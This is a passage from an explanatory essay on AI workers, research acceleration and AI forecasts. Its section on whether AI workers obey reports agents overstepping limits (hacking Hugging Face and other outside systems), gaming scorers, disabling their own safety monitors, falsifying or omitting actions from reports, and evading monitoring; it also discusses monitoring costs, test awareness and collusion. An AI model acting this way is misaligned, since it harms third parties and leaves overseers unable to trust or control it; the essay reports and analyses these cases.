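AI workers can also take over the remaining steps. In the 40-hour feature, faster coding left 22 hours of work. An AI reviewer that removed the 8 hours of human review would leave 14, so the feature would be finished almost three times as fast as at the start. Writing now takes only two hours, so speeding it up further would save little, and the next gain would come from the reviewer. Demirer and colleagues prove a version of this in their model. If two tools raise output equally at their own steps, the one that acts closer to the finished product raises final output more.

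The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint at Anthropic, which called it a textbook example of Amdahl's law. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change before it joins the company's code. The company estimated that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Catching them would have helped, since experienced engineers had missed them, but about two thirds of the bugs would have remained.

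Most programmers still stay involved when they use AI for code review. In a survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Between 39 and 46 percent used it to draft comments that they checked or edited, while only 13 to 23 percent let it comment on its own.

Experiments don't support the general rule that a person working with an AI system does better than either alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do worse than the better of the two when the task was to make a decision, and did better when the task was to create something.

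Whether people and AI did better together than either did alone depended largely on which was better at the task to begin with. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time and people 55 percent. Together they were right 69 percent of the time, because people sometimes overruled the AI when it was right. In another experiment, on identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. The people who knew more about birds than the AI did could also tell when to trust it.

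These experiments date from before AI agents and mostly involve single judgements. Still, they suggest that a human check is worthwhile when the person knows the subject better than the system, and may make the result worse when she doesn't. The director should check the experimental plan, because her scientists know their bacteria, but she may add little by reading 40,000 lines of file-conversion code. As AI workers improve, people will be able to drop more checks without losing accuracy, so the unassisted share of a project will shrink. People will still do the checks for which nobody has found a better judge and those the law requires a person to do.

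### AI research at the AI companies

AI companies offer nearly ideal conditions for AI workers, so if extra workers speed up research anywhere, the effect should appear there first.

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*. Claude at least "collaborates" on more than 90 percent of the work, meaning it does large pieces under close direction. It doesn't work fully alone in any area Anthropic measured. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that more than 30,000 agents do research and engineering at the company at any one time.

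*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured the share of its AI R&D work that Claude leads. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having Claude grade Claude and the lack of a standard method. The rise from 1 to 26 percent in six months is probably too large to be a quirk of the grading, but the exact figure deserves little trust.

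Anthropic also reported in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card that it found no sustained twofold acceleration of AI progress. This is consistent with Claude doing 26 percent of the work. If Claude did that share instantly and the rest went no faster, research would speed up by a factor of only 1/0.74, or about 1.35.

They are harder to reconcile with what the staff say. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with its best model than they would without any AI, and the median answer was four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. But even a real fourfold gain in people's own output wouldn't necessarily double the pace of research, because researchers also wait for chips. Writing the code for a three-week training run more quickly doesn't shorten the run.

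More capable AI could also help to build still more capable AI, and this feedback might eventually overwhelm the bottlenecks. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong it would have to be. They ask when AI progress would keep speeding up by itself, even if a company added no people and no chips. The answer is that the product of three numbers must exceed 1:

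1. How fast algorithms improve for a given growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the number is about 1.
2. How much better algorithms improve the models. Each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index.
3. How much one more point on that index raises research productivity. Nobody has measured this properly.

The product exceeds 1 if the third number is greater than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate its present value. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. If the gain since then is fourfold, each point has added about 9 percent, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. Reaching the 15 percent threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain.

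The 9 percent figure is probably too high, because it relies on what staff believe about their own productivity. It also combines a survey about one model with the test score of another, and averages over a period in which the effect was almost certainly growing. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the feedback is too weak now but may not stay that way. They also expect any acceleration to come first in work that software can check, such as programming and mathematics, and perhaps to remain limited to such work for a while.

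Even if research were completely automated, adding more researchers might not speed it up proportionally. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that twice as many factories make twice as many goods, but two research teams that discover the same thing have made only one discovery. More researchers help only as far as somebody can divide the work into different useful pieces and combine the results. A robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers it has, because they have to find, install and test each improvement before looking for the next.

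Standard models of an "intelligence explosion" leave out this limit. When Trammell adds it, the result depends on how quickly methods for dividing up research improve. If they keep pace with the number of AI researchers, the usual forecast of an explosion doesn't change. If they improve more slowly, the explosion comes later, and if they improve very slowly, research grows faster than before but doesn't accelerate indefinitely. He thinks an explosion is still likely once research is automated. To test this, he suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed time and seeing at what group size extra agents stop helping.

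### Seven hundred mathematics papers

Mathematics should be close to the ideal case for extra AI workers, since it needs no patients, bacteria or month-long training runs. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

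Even in mathematics, human checking can quickly become the bottleneck. If a specialist needed two weeks to check each of the 722 manuscripts, the whole set would take about thirty years of one person's work. Lean removes most of that burden for results that have a formal proof, because a computer can verify the proof. A mathematician still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the claim in the title, and decide whether the result is interesting. The count of 722 shows how much the model can write, but how far it has advanced mathematics depends on how many of the results hold up when checked and whether other mathematicians find a use for them.

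### Slow adoption against a century in a decade

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest case for expecting slow effects. They think AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, and spreading those products through society. Invention can go very fast without the spread of products speeding up, because firms have to change how they work, employees have to learn new habits, and regulators and courts have to adapt.

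Electricity is Narayanan and Kapoor's best precedent. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own small motor and laid out the whole factory around the flow of work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect even slower adoption in medicine or transport, because people can establish that a system is reliable only through long experience in the real world, and mistakes during that time kill people.

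Surveys of firms mostly suggest that AI's gains are small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 percent over the next three. Even with unlimited AI tools, one software company needed ten months to reach its target. According to He and colleagues, *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) found that the benefits went mostly to experienced developers.

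AI use has spread much faster than electric motors did. In a 2026 survey, over 70 percent of developers said they used AI daily. Turning that use into results has been slower. Aschenbrenner's AI remote worker would speed that up too, because it would need few new arrangements. The comparison with electricity therefore fits AI tools better than it would fit a true AI worker.

The research organisation Forethought offers the most direct challenge to the slow view. Its paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. The argument is about growth rates:

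1. The world's human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year.
2. The computing power available to run AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and models of a given ability become about ten times cheaper to run. Together these allow about 25 times as many AI researchers each year.
3. At some point AI systems will contribute as much research effort as all human researchers.
4. If the trends still hold at that point, total effort will grow from 2 units (one human, one AI) to about 26 within a year. That is a thirteenfold increase where the world is used to 5 percent.
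5. So large an increase would outweigh the tendency of discoveries to become harder to make.

Better training could also make each AI researcher more capable, so *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats 25-fold as a low estimate. More recent data broadly support the second step. Capacity to run agents most recently grew 4.6-fold a year, and prices fell 5- to 13-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives yearly growth of 23- to 60-fold, although capacity will probably grow more slowly in future.

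Slow adoption in the wider economy does little to weaken this argument. Research could accelerate in a few hundred laboratories and AI companies while most firms went on as before, just as a handful of organisations developed the technologies of the last century before everyone else bought them. The argument would be much weaker if the third step never came because AI workers could not do whole research jobs or learn from them, or if the fifth step failed because thirteen times as much thinking did not lead to many more discoveries.

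Amdahl's law quantifies the second of these dangers. For a field to advance ten times as fast, the steps that AI can't speed up must take less than a tenth of the total time the work takes now, unless the field can run far more experiments in parallel or needs far fewer of them. Mathematics may meet that condition, but antibiotic research clearly doesn't today, because it depends on tests in cultures, animals and patients. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts much of this, and predicts faster progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology than in particle physics or drug development.

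The hardest part to judge is how many experiments a field needs. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a Second Thoughts essay from the time of GPT-4, argued that AI researchers much better than people might make progress only about three times as fast if it comes from a long series of small steps, each depending on the result of the last. The factor could be a thousand if people regularly overlook discoveries that existing data would already support. The essay also predicted that a million Einsteins on one project would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for results, which is still a fair objection to estimates based only on the number of minds.

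The director could easily find out which case her own field more closely resembles. She has ten years of measurements that nobody has analysed together, and her AI workers can search them for overlooked patterns without growing new cultures. If they find several good drug candidates, she will have saved years of searching, but patients outside the trials will still have to wait for the trials to finish.

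## Whether AI workers will do what they are asked

Suppose one of the director's AI workers reports that it has converted all 3,000 data files and that every check passed. In fact, the worker couldn't convert forty of them, so it left them out and loosened the check. The finished table would look the same as if the report were true. Somebody would have to open the files to find out, which is work the director took on AI workers to avoid.

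An employer sees what a worker delivers but not everything the worker did to produce it, a problem economists call hidden action. She can accept the risk or watch the worker, which uses up some of the time she hoped to save. If every AI worker needed a human to watch it, humanity would gain very few extra minds, however capable the workers were.

### The price of watching

Suppose each of the director's two hundred workers finishes five jobs a day, and a proper check takes 15 minutes. Checking every job would take 250 hours a day, but her six scientists have 48 working hours between them. If they spent a quarter of those hours on checks, they could check the work of about ten workers.

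She doesn't have to check everything, though. A check that reliably finds faults is worth making when

chance of a hidden fault × hours the fault would cost > hours the check takes

If a fault takes two working days to fix, a 15-minute check saves time only when more than about one job in 64 has a fault. If a fault could ruin ten years of data, a loss of perhaps 10,000 hours, the check is worth doing even when only one job in 40,000 has one. The director would do better to give the workers copies of the data and keep the originals out of their reach. But restricting an AI worker's access also reduces the number of jobs it can do from start to finish.

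TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that people have to correct. Recorded contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI rose 77 percent between January and September 2026, partly because existing staff moved to that work. Only some of that work is watching agents.

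### How AI workers differ from employees

Occasional checks work on people mainly because people fear being caught. Suppose dismissal would cost an employee $50,000 in wages and reputation. A 5 percent chance of being caught and dismissed then outweighs any gain of less than $2,500 from cheating, so the employer can leave 95 percent of the work unchecked. Dennett's objection to robots that sign contracts also applies here, because an AI worker has no wage or reference to lose. Its developer does have a reputation and may retrain a model that drives customers away, but only long after the instance that did the work has finished.

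Correlated errors are a problem here as well. An employer with one dishonest bookkeeper can dismiss him and keep the others, but if one instance hides a failed conversion, the other 199 may well do the same. Using another AI system to supervise the instances saves human time, but if it runs on the same model, it may share their blind spots. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* (If Anyone Builds It) argues that sufficiently capable AI systems would collude against the people who had them oversee each other.

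An employer or developer can test an AI worker beforehand far more thoroughly than any job applicant. A model that oversteps its instructions in 1 percent of jobs has about a 5 percent chance (0.99^300) of showing no violations in 300 independent test runs. A clean record over 300 runs is therefore good evidence that the true rate is below 1 percent, but a model doing a thousand jobs a day could still commit up to ten violations daily.

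The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in the test and on the job, which is becoming harder to justify. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI has acknowledged that each new generation of its models recognises tests more easily. Newer models can therefore detect that a test environment is artificial even when earlier ones did not.

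### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data and had no part in the tests. These numbers come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices.

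The agents joined in although they had noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could get a passing score. Many had tasks that were impossible because of an unintended fault in the test. An employer can also easily set an impossible task by accident, and she needs a worker who will tell her so.

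The share of 700 in 1,200 is alarming, but most of the 1,200 agents had gone looking for a way to cheat, so it doesn't follow that more than half of any AI workforce would rebel. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the attackers were 3.5 percent of the total, and a smaller share if it launched more. Neither percentage is a basis for predicting what would happen in a laboratory that converts data files.

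Hidden actions by AI agents can be expensive to investigate. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had falsified some of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 worth of AI services, which OpenAI provided free. They still had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the published report, although METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted.

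### Other companies and ordinary work

Other AI companies have had similar incidents to OpenAI's. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists cases in which Anthropic's Claude models entered the systems of three real organisations between April and July, and a Google Gemini model entered those of three companies in May. Both companies' models had reached the open internet from badly configured test environments. In July, an Anthropic model also sent the Philadelphia police a false anonymous tip about a homicide. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that a British safety evaluation found that agents running on the two companies' models took unauthorised actions online.

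By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to the Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). Most of the incidents may have been much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face.

Some agents have also overstepped in everyday use. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* cites a Reuters report that Meta's agent Muse read employees' private Signal messages. Meta called these isolated incidents. The article also cites NewCore, which sells security for AI agents and so profits from such worries. NewCore found that two xAI agents tried 31 times in five days to get into staff accounts, though none of the attempts gave them access to employee data. One owner had told his agent four times not to act on its own, and an employer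 would dismiss a person who ignored the same instruction that often.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and what followed

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In late September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company was shelving the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that an OpenAI document of 18 November describes a postponement to allow more time to meet its safety criteria. By then OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

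The successor isn't clearly more trustworthy than the models before it. According to its safety documentation, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, which is a serious step backwards for an employer who sees only the report and the result.

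OpenAI had further trouble with its in-house agents in October. On 3 October, an agent told not to send messages on the workplace chat app switched off safety alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, another agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, removed its own monitor while copying code and then told the programmer that it hadn't. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI doesn't yet know whether such agents follow instructions too zealously or tend to evade monitoring. The first agent may only have read its instructions too broadly. The second agent's false report is harder to excuse, though the agent might not have recognised what it had removed.

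A smaller case that became public the same month is almost a textbook example of hidden action. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that an OpenAI research agent spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report.

### Whether the problem grows with ability

There is good reason to expect trouble from more capable models, because developers train them with rewards for measured success, and a more capable model can find more unintended ways to score well. Models already cheat sometimes on the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons, which makes those measurements less reliable. A more capable model may also be better at hiding what it does. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring of its written reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra.

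According to Exame, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some unreleased models are more capable and harder to control, and that the companies might never release some of them. The companies have confirmed specific safety measures, including pauses in training, but no general halt to releases. If the companies keep their best models in-house for this reason, the country of geniuses could exist, but no one outside the companies could recruit from it.

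In a September essay, reported in IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026), Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He runs a competitor of OpenAI, but his own company's models had also broken into outside systems. One of the Hugging Face investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

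The danger can grow even if models misbehave less often. If a new model oversteps half as often as the old one but causes ten times as much damage each time, the expected damage is five times as high. The director would then have to check more of its work or give it less access.

However, OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models in the July tests were working under reduced safeguards and had been asked to break into software. It also claims that GPT-6 Astra respects security boundaries and stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. If that is right, a more capable model can also be more obedient.

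In a November study described by Infobae, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found better evidence that tests can exaggerate the problem. They compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in roughly similar situations from anonymised records of real programming work. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57 to 84 percent of cases in the test, compared with 5 to 24 percent in real use.

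The models seem to have done worse because they guessed wrong about what the test measured. Agents that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61 percent of the time. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material succeeded 23 percent of the time, presumably because they treated the warning as a trick. This is only partly reassuring for an employer, because overall success in the test was 46 percent, and even with the largest gap added, agents would ignore about one warning in six in real use. That estimate is rough because the gap and the success rate differ between models.

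The conditions of the July tests also can't explain the complaints about Muse or what happened in October, when OpenAI's agents were doing ordinary coding jobs. The evidence supports the narrower claim that an attack by hundreds of agents is a poor guide to everyday work, but that smaller violations and false reports do occur there. Nobody has published a reliable per-job rate for these problems, which is the number an employer most needs.

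### Training the faults away

Developers might be able to remove such faults by training, and AI workers might do much of the work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents on Claude Opus 4.8 tackle ten faults, including deception, power seeking, flattery of the user's opinions and gaming a measure of success. Five agents worked on each fault:

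1. The agents read a survey of earlier research, and each proposed a training method.
2. A monitor, also on Claude Opus 4.8, checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions.
3. The agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests of the fault and rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.
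5. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

Each test measured what share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result training closed. The program combined these shares with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. A method that closed 50 percent of the gap on one test and 2 percent on another would score 10 percent, whereas an ordinary average would give 26 percent. A method that made no progress on one test would score zero.

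The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also beat the untrained model on a test the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven faults where experienced researchers had proposed methods, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, usually within a working day. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair contest, because the 28 researchers had one attempt each and the agents' winner was the best of about 150.

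The full system reduced faults but did not remove them. In some of the runs on flattery, it closed only about a quarter of the gap. The main experiments used models with 2 to 7 billion weights, far smaller than the ones an employer would recruit. In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65 percent on safety, compared with 72 percent for the released version after Anthropic's full training.

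The study's main limit is that the agents could work only on faults that somebody already knew how to measure. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements last through long further training on other tasks, and they note that some faults may appear only during work that lasts for days. A method that passes short tests may therefore not change the kind of conduct seen in July.

Training against one fault can also make another worse. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects the cause was training meant to help models resist malicious instructions, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. To guard against such trade-offs in their trial on Claude, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly worsened one of the ten faults,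 but this can't protect against worsening faults outside those ten.

The automated researchers also needed watching. A monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent, for cheating. In most of the 39, the researchers resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, while in eight they tried to mislead the reviewer. None of this cheating produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported as a success, but the count excludes any cheating the monitor missed.

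### Who answers for an AI worker's acts

An AI worker can't appear in court as a defendant or pay damages, so courts have to look for a person or company behind it, and it is often unclear which one. The developer, the company that provides the computers, the firm that deploys the agent and the person who instructs it could each be liable, and Tribune Online calls the division of blame among them a grey area. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted by Daily Caller News Foundation, compares whoever releases an agent to the owner of a dog that bites someone, who can't escape blame by saying that the dog went rogue.

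On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. Bonta rejects the idea of rogue machines and blames a company culture that put growth before safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI says he has singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

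The suit relies on general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, not on a law about AI agents. California is asking the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, take away profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The complaint says OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times in testing. If the court counted 80 violations, each defendant would pay at most $200,000, though the court could count them differently. Orders to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter much more. No court has ruled on the claims.

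Even a victory for California wouldn't settle whether the director would be liable for what her AI workers did. OpenAI both developed the agents and set their tasks, whereas she would be giving instructions and access to workers that another company had trained. If one of them broke into a hospital's database to find more measurements, the hospital might sue her laboratory, the AI company or both. She would be wise to assume she could be held responsible, and to withhold any access if she couldn't accept the consequences of its misuse.

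## When it could happen, and how far the dates can be trusted

In 1965 the economist Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1985 they could do hardly any of it. The cautious version of the forecast about AI workers is nearly the same and also looks twenty years ahead, so it is fair to ask what has changed.

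### The record since 1950

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 predictions of human-level AI from a collection that goes back to 1950. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range. Predicted dates fifty years apart were common, and 15 of the 95 predictions had already failed.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular suspicions about such predictions. It seems to be wrong that people expect AI near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. They found some support for the suspicion that people place AI about twenty years away, whatever the current year. Of the 62 predictions the study classed as expert, 21 were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the other 33.

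*Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book, quotes his remark that twenty years is the "sweet spot" for people who predict radical change, because it is near enough to attract attention but far enough away that the predictor may have retired by then. But these incentives don't explain why people would choose twenty years in particular. One participant pointed out that market economists, who have similar incentives, usually forecast at most five years ahead.

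The study's most quoted finding, that experts predict no differently from anyone else, came from a mistake, as Armstrong and Sotala agree. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the data never recorded who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column showing how each person made the prediction. Some people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by profession. Among researchers who worked on general AI, 54 percent predicted it would arrive in 10 to 25 years, compared with 27 percent of other AI researchers. The general-AI researchers may have known more, or people who already expected success may have chosen that field.

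The cluster of predictions at around twenty years remained after the correction. AI Impacts also cleaned the data, which left 65 predictions, and describes the results in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. People who made predictions before 2000 and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away, so the predicted date moved later as time passed. We would expect this if people were choosing a convenient number of years. However, most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so the number had little time to shrink.

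The pioneers seem to have been too optimistic. All six predictions made before 1980 were for less than 30 years ahead, the median in the data. The chance of that happening by luck is 1.6 percent (one half to the sixth power). But the pioneers may not have spoken for their field. When the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in 1972, their answers were spread fairly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. People who volunteer a prediction in public also tend to give dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answer surveys.

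### What has changed since Simon

This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure of a date, but it is much weaker evidence that AI workers won't exist by 2046. Someone who had rejected every twenty-year forecast of human-level AI since 1950 would have been right about every one whose date has passed, but the same habit would make them reject the first correct forecast too.

Armstrong and Sotala blamed the poor predictions largely on a lack of feedback. In 1965 Simon had no series of machines doing longer and longer pieces of paid work to check his prediction against, so he had to wait decades to find out that he was wrong. Today's forecasters can compare their expectations with new models every few months.

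The expected dates have also begun to move earlier. AI Impacts regularly surveys AI researchers about when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was around 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, and it is now 2042. In about four years, the distance has shrunk from 38 years to 16. A habit of always saying "twenty years" would have kept the distance constant, so it can't explain the change, although a shared mood could.

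Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish between "grind" and "insight". People are fairly good at predicting how long grind, or work of a known kind, will take, such as finishing a video game. Nobody can say when a mathematician will prove the Riemann hypothesis, because that takes insight, an idea nobody has had yet. Extrapolating from recent progress is therefore reasonable only if more of the same work can produce AI workers. LeCun thinks it can't, because he expects language models to fall short of human-level intelligence however far companies develop them. If he is right, the trends below could continue for years without leading to a full AI worker.

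Newer forecasts have had a better record than Simon's. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews a survey from six years before ChatGPT, in which AI researchers gave dates for 32 milestones. It concludes that they judged the overall pace about right, though the scoring is subjective. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the past 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the public both expected much slower progress than occurred. AI experts expected somewhat slower progress, and the heads of AI companies expected slightly faster. By Todd's rule of thumb, what a company head expected in six months took six to 18 months.

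Todd's result is a reason to take short-range forecasts more seriously than their reputation suggests. But a forecast about the next 18 months can cover only the early steps towards an AI worker, and a forecaster could be right about those steps and still be wrong about AI doing whole jobs.

### Current forecasts

Amodei told Patel early in 2026 that he saw a 90 percent chance of a "country of geniuses" within ten years. He put 5 percent on events that would delay progress, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed its chip factories. He put the other 5 percent on AI never quite mastering work whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

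The earliest dates in a detailed forecast come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than the top human experts at virtually everything before 2028. For all these dates, they assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

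In July 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting platform Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. To count, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test (convincing people trying to expose it that it is human), answer exam questions, write programs and assemble a complicated model car. In October 2025, Karpathy estimated that agents one could employ like an intern were about a decade away.

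The Forecasting Research Institute has the most cautious panel. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), it defines AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median forecast for its arrival is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

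We can compare these forecasts by the chance each gives of arrival by the end of 2046. If a forecast gives only a median date, we can assume that the chance of arrival is the same in every year until it happens. If the median is m years away, the chance within twenty years is then 1 − 0.5^(20/m). For the survey with a median of 2042, m is about 16, which gives 58 percent.

| Forecaster | What has to exist | Stated date or chance | Rough chance by 2046 |
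|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A country of geniuses | 90% within ten years | About 95% |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | 35–65% before 2028 | Perhaps 90%, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus | One system that passes four varied tests | Median October 2032 | About 90% |
| Karpathy | An agent employable like an intern | About 2035 | About 80% |
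| AI Impacts' survey | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Median 2042 | About 60% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in non-physical jobs | Median 2047, if before 2100 | About 40%, if they share the experts' 80% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | Median 2050, if before 2100 | About 35% |
| LeCun and Marcus | Human-level intelligence or AGI | No date in the criticisms above | No basis for a number |

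Assuming a constant chance each year gives too high a probability for forecasts with the earliest dates. If people expect AI workers in 2028 and none appear, they will have learned that something in the argument was wrong, so the chance for each later year should fall. For Lifland and colleagues, the assumption would give nearly 100 percent, which is more than they claim. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Halstead gave only an 80 percent chance of an automated programmer by January 2035. The 90 percent in the table is a guess that allows for that caution and for their later forecast of faster progress.

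The panel's median estimates are an 80 percent chance that AGI arrives and, if it does, a 50 percent chance that it arrives by 2050. Multiplying them gives about a 40 percent chance by 2050, and somewhat less by 2046. This is approximate, because the two medians may come from different people. Suppose three panelists put the chance of AGI this century at 95, 80 and 50 percent and, if it does arrive, the chance that it comes by 2050 at 30, 90 and 50 percent. The medians are 80 and 50 percent, and their product is 40 percent. But multiplying each panelist's own two estimates gives about 29, 72 and 25 percent, with a median of 29.

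The wording of the question can matter as much as the choice of panel. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For the automation of every occupation, they gave even odds by 2116, although an occupation is just a collection of tasks. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, the economist Robin Hanson asked researchers how far their own subfield had come toward human-level ability in twenty years. Most said a tenth of the way or less, which implies about two hundred years in all at a steady pace.

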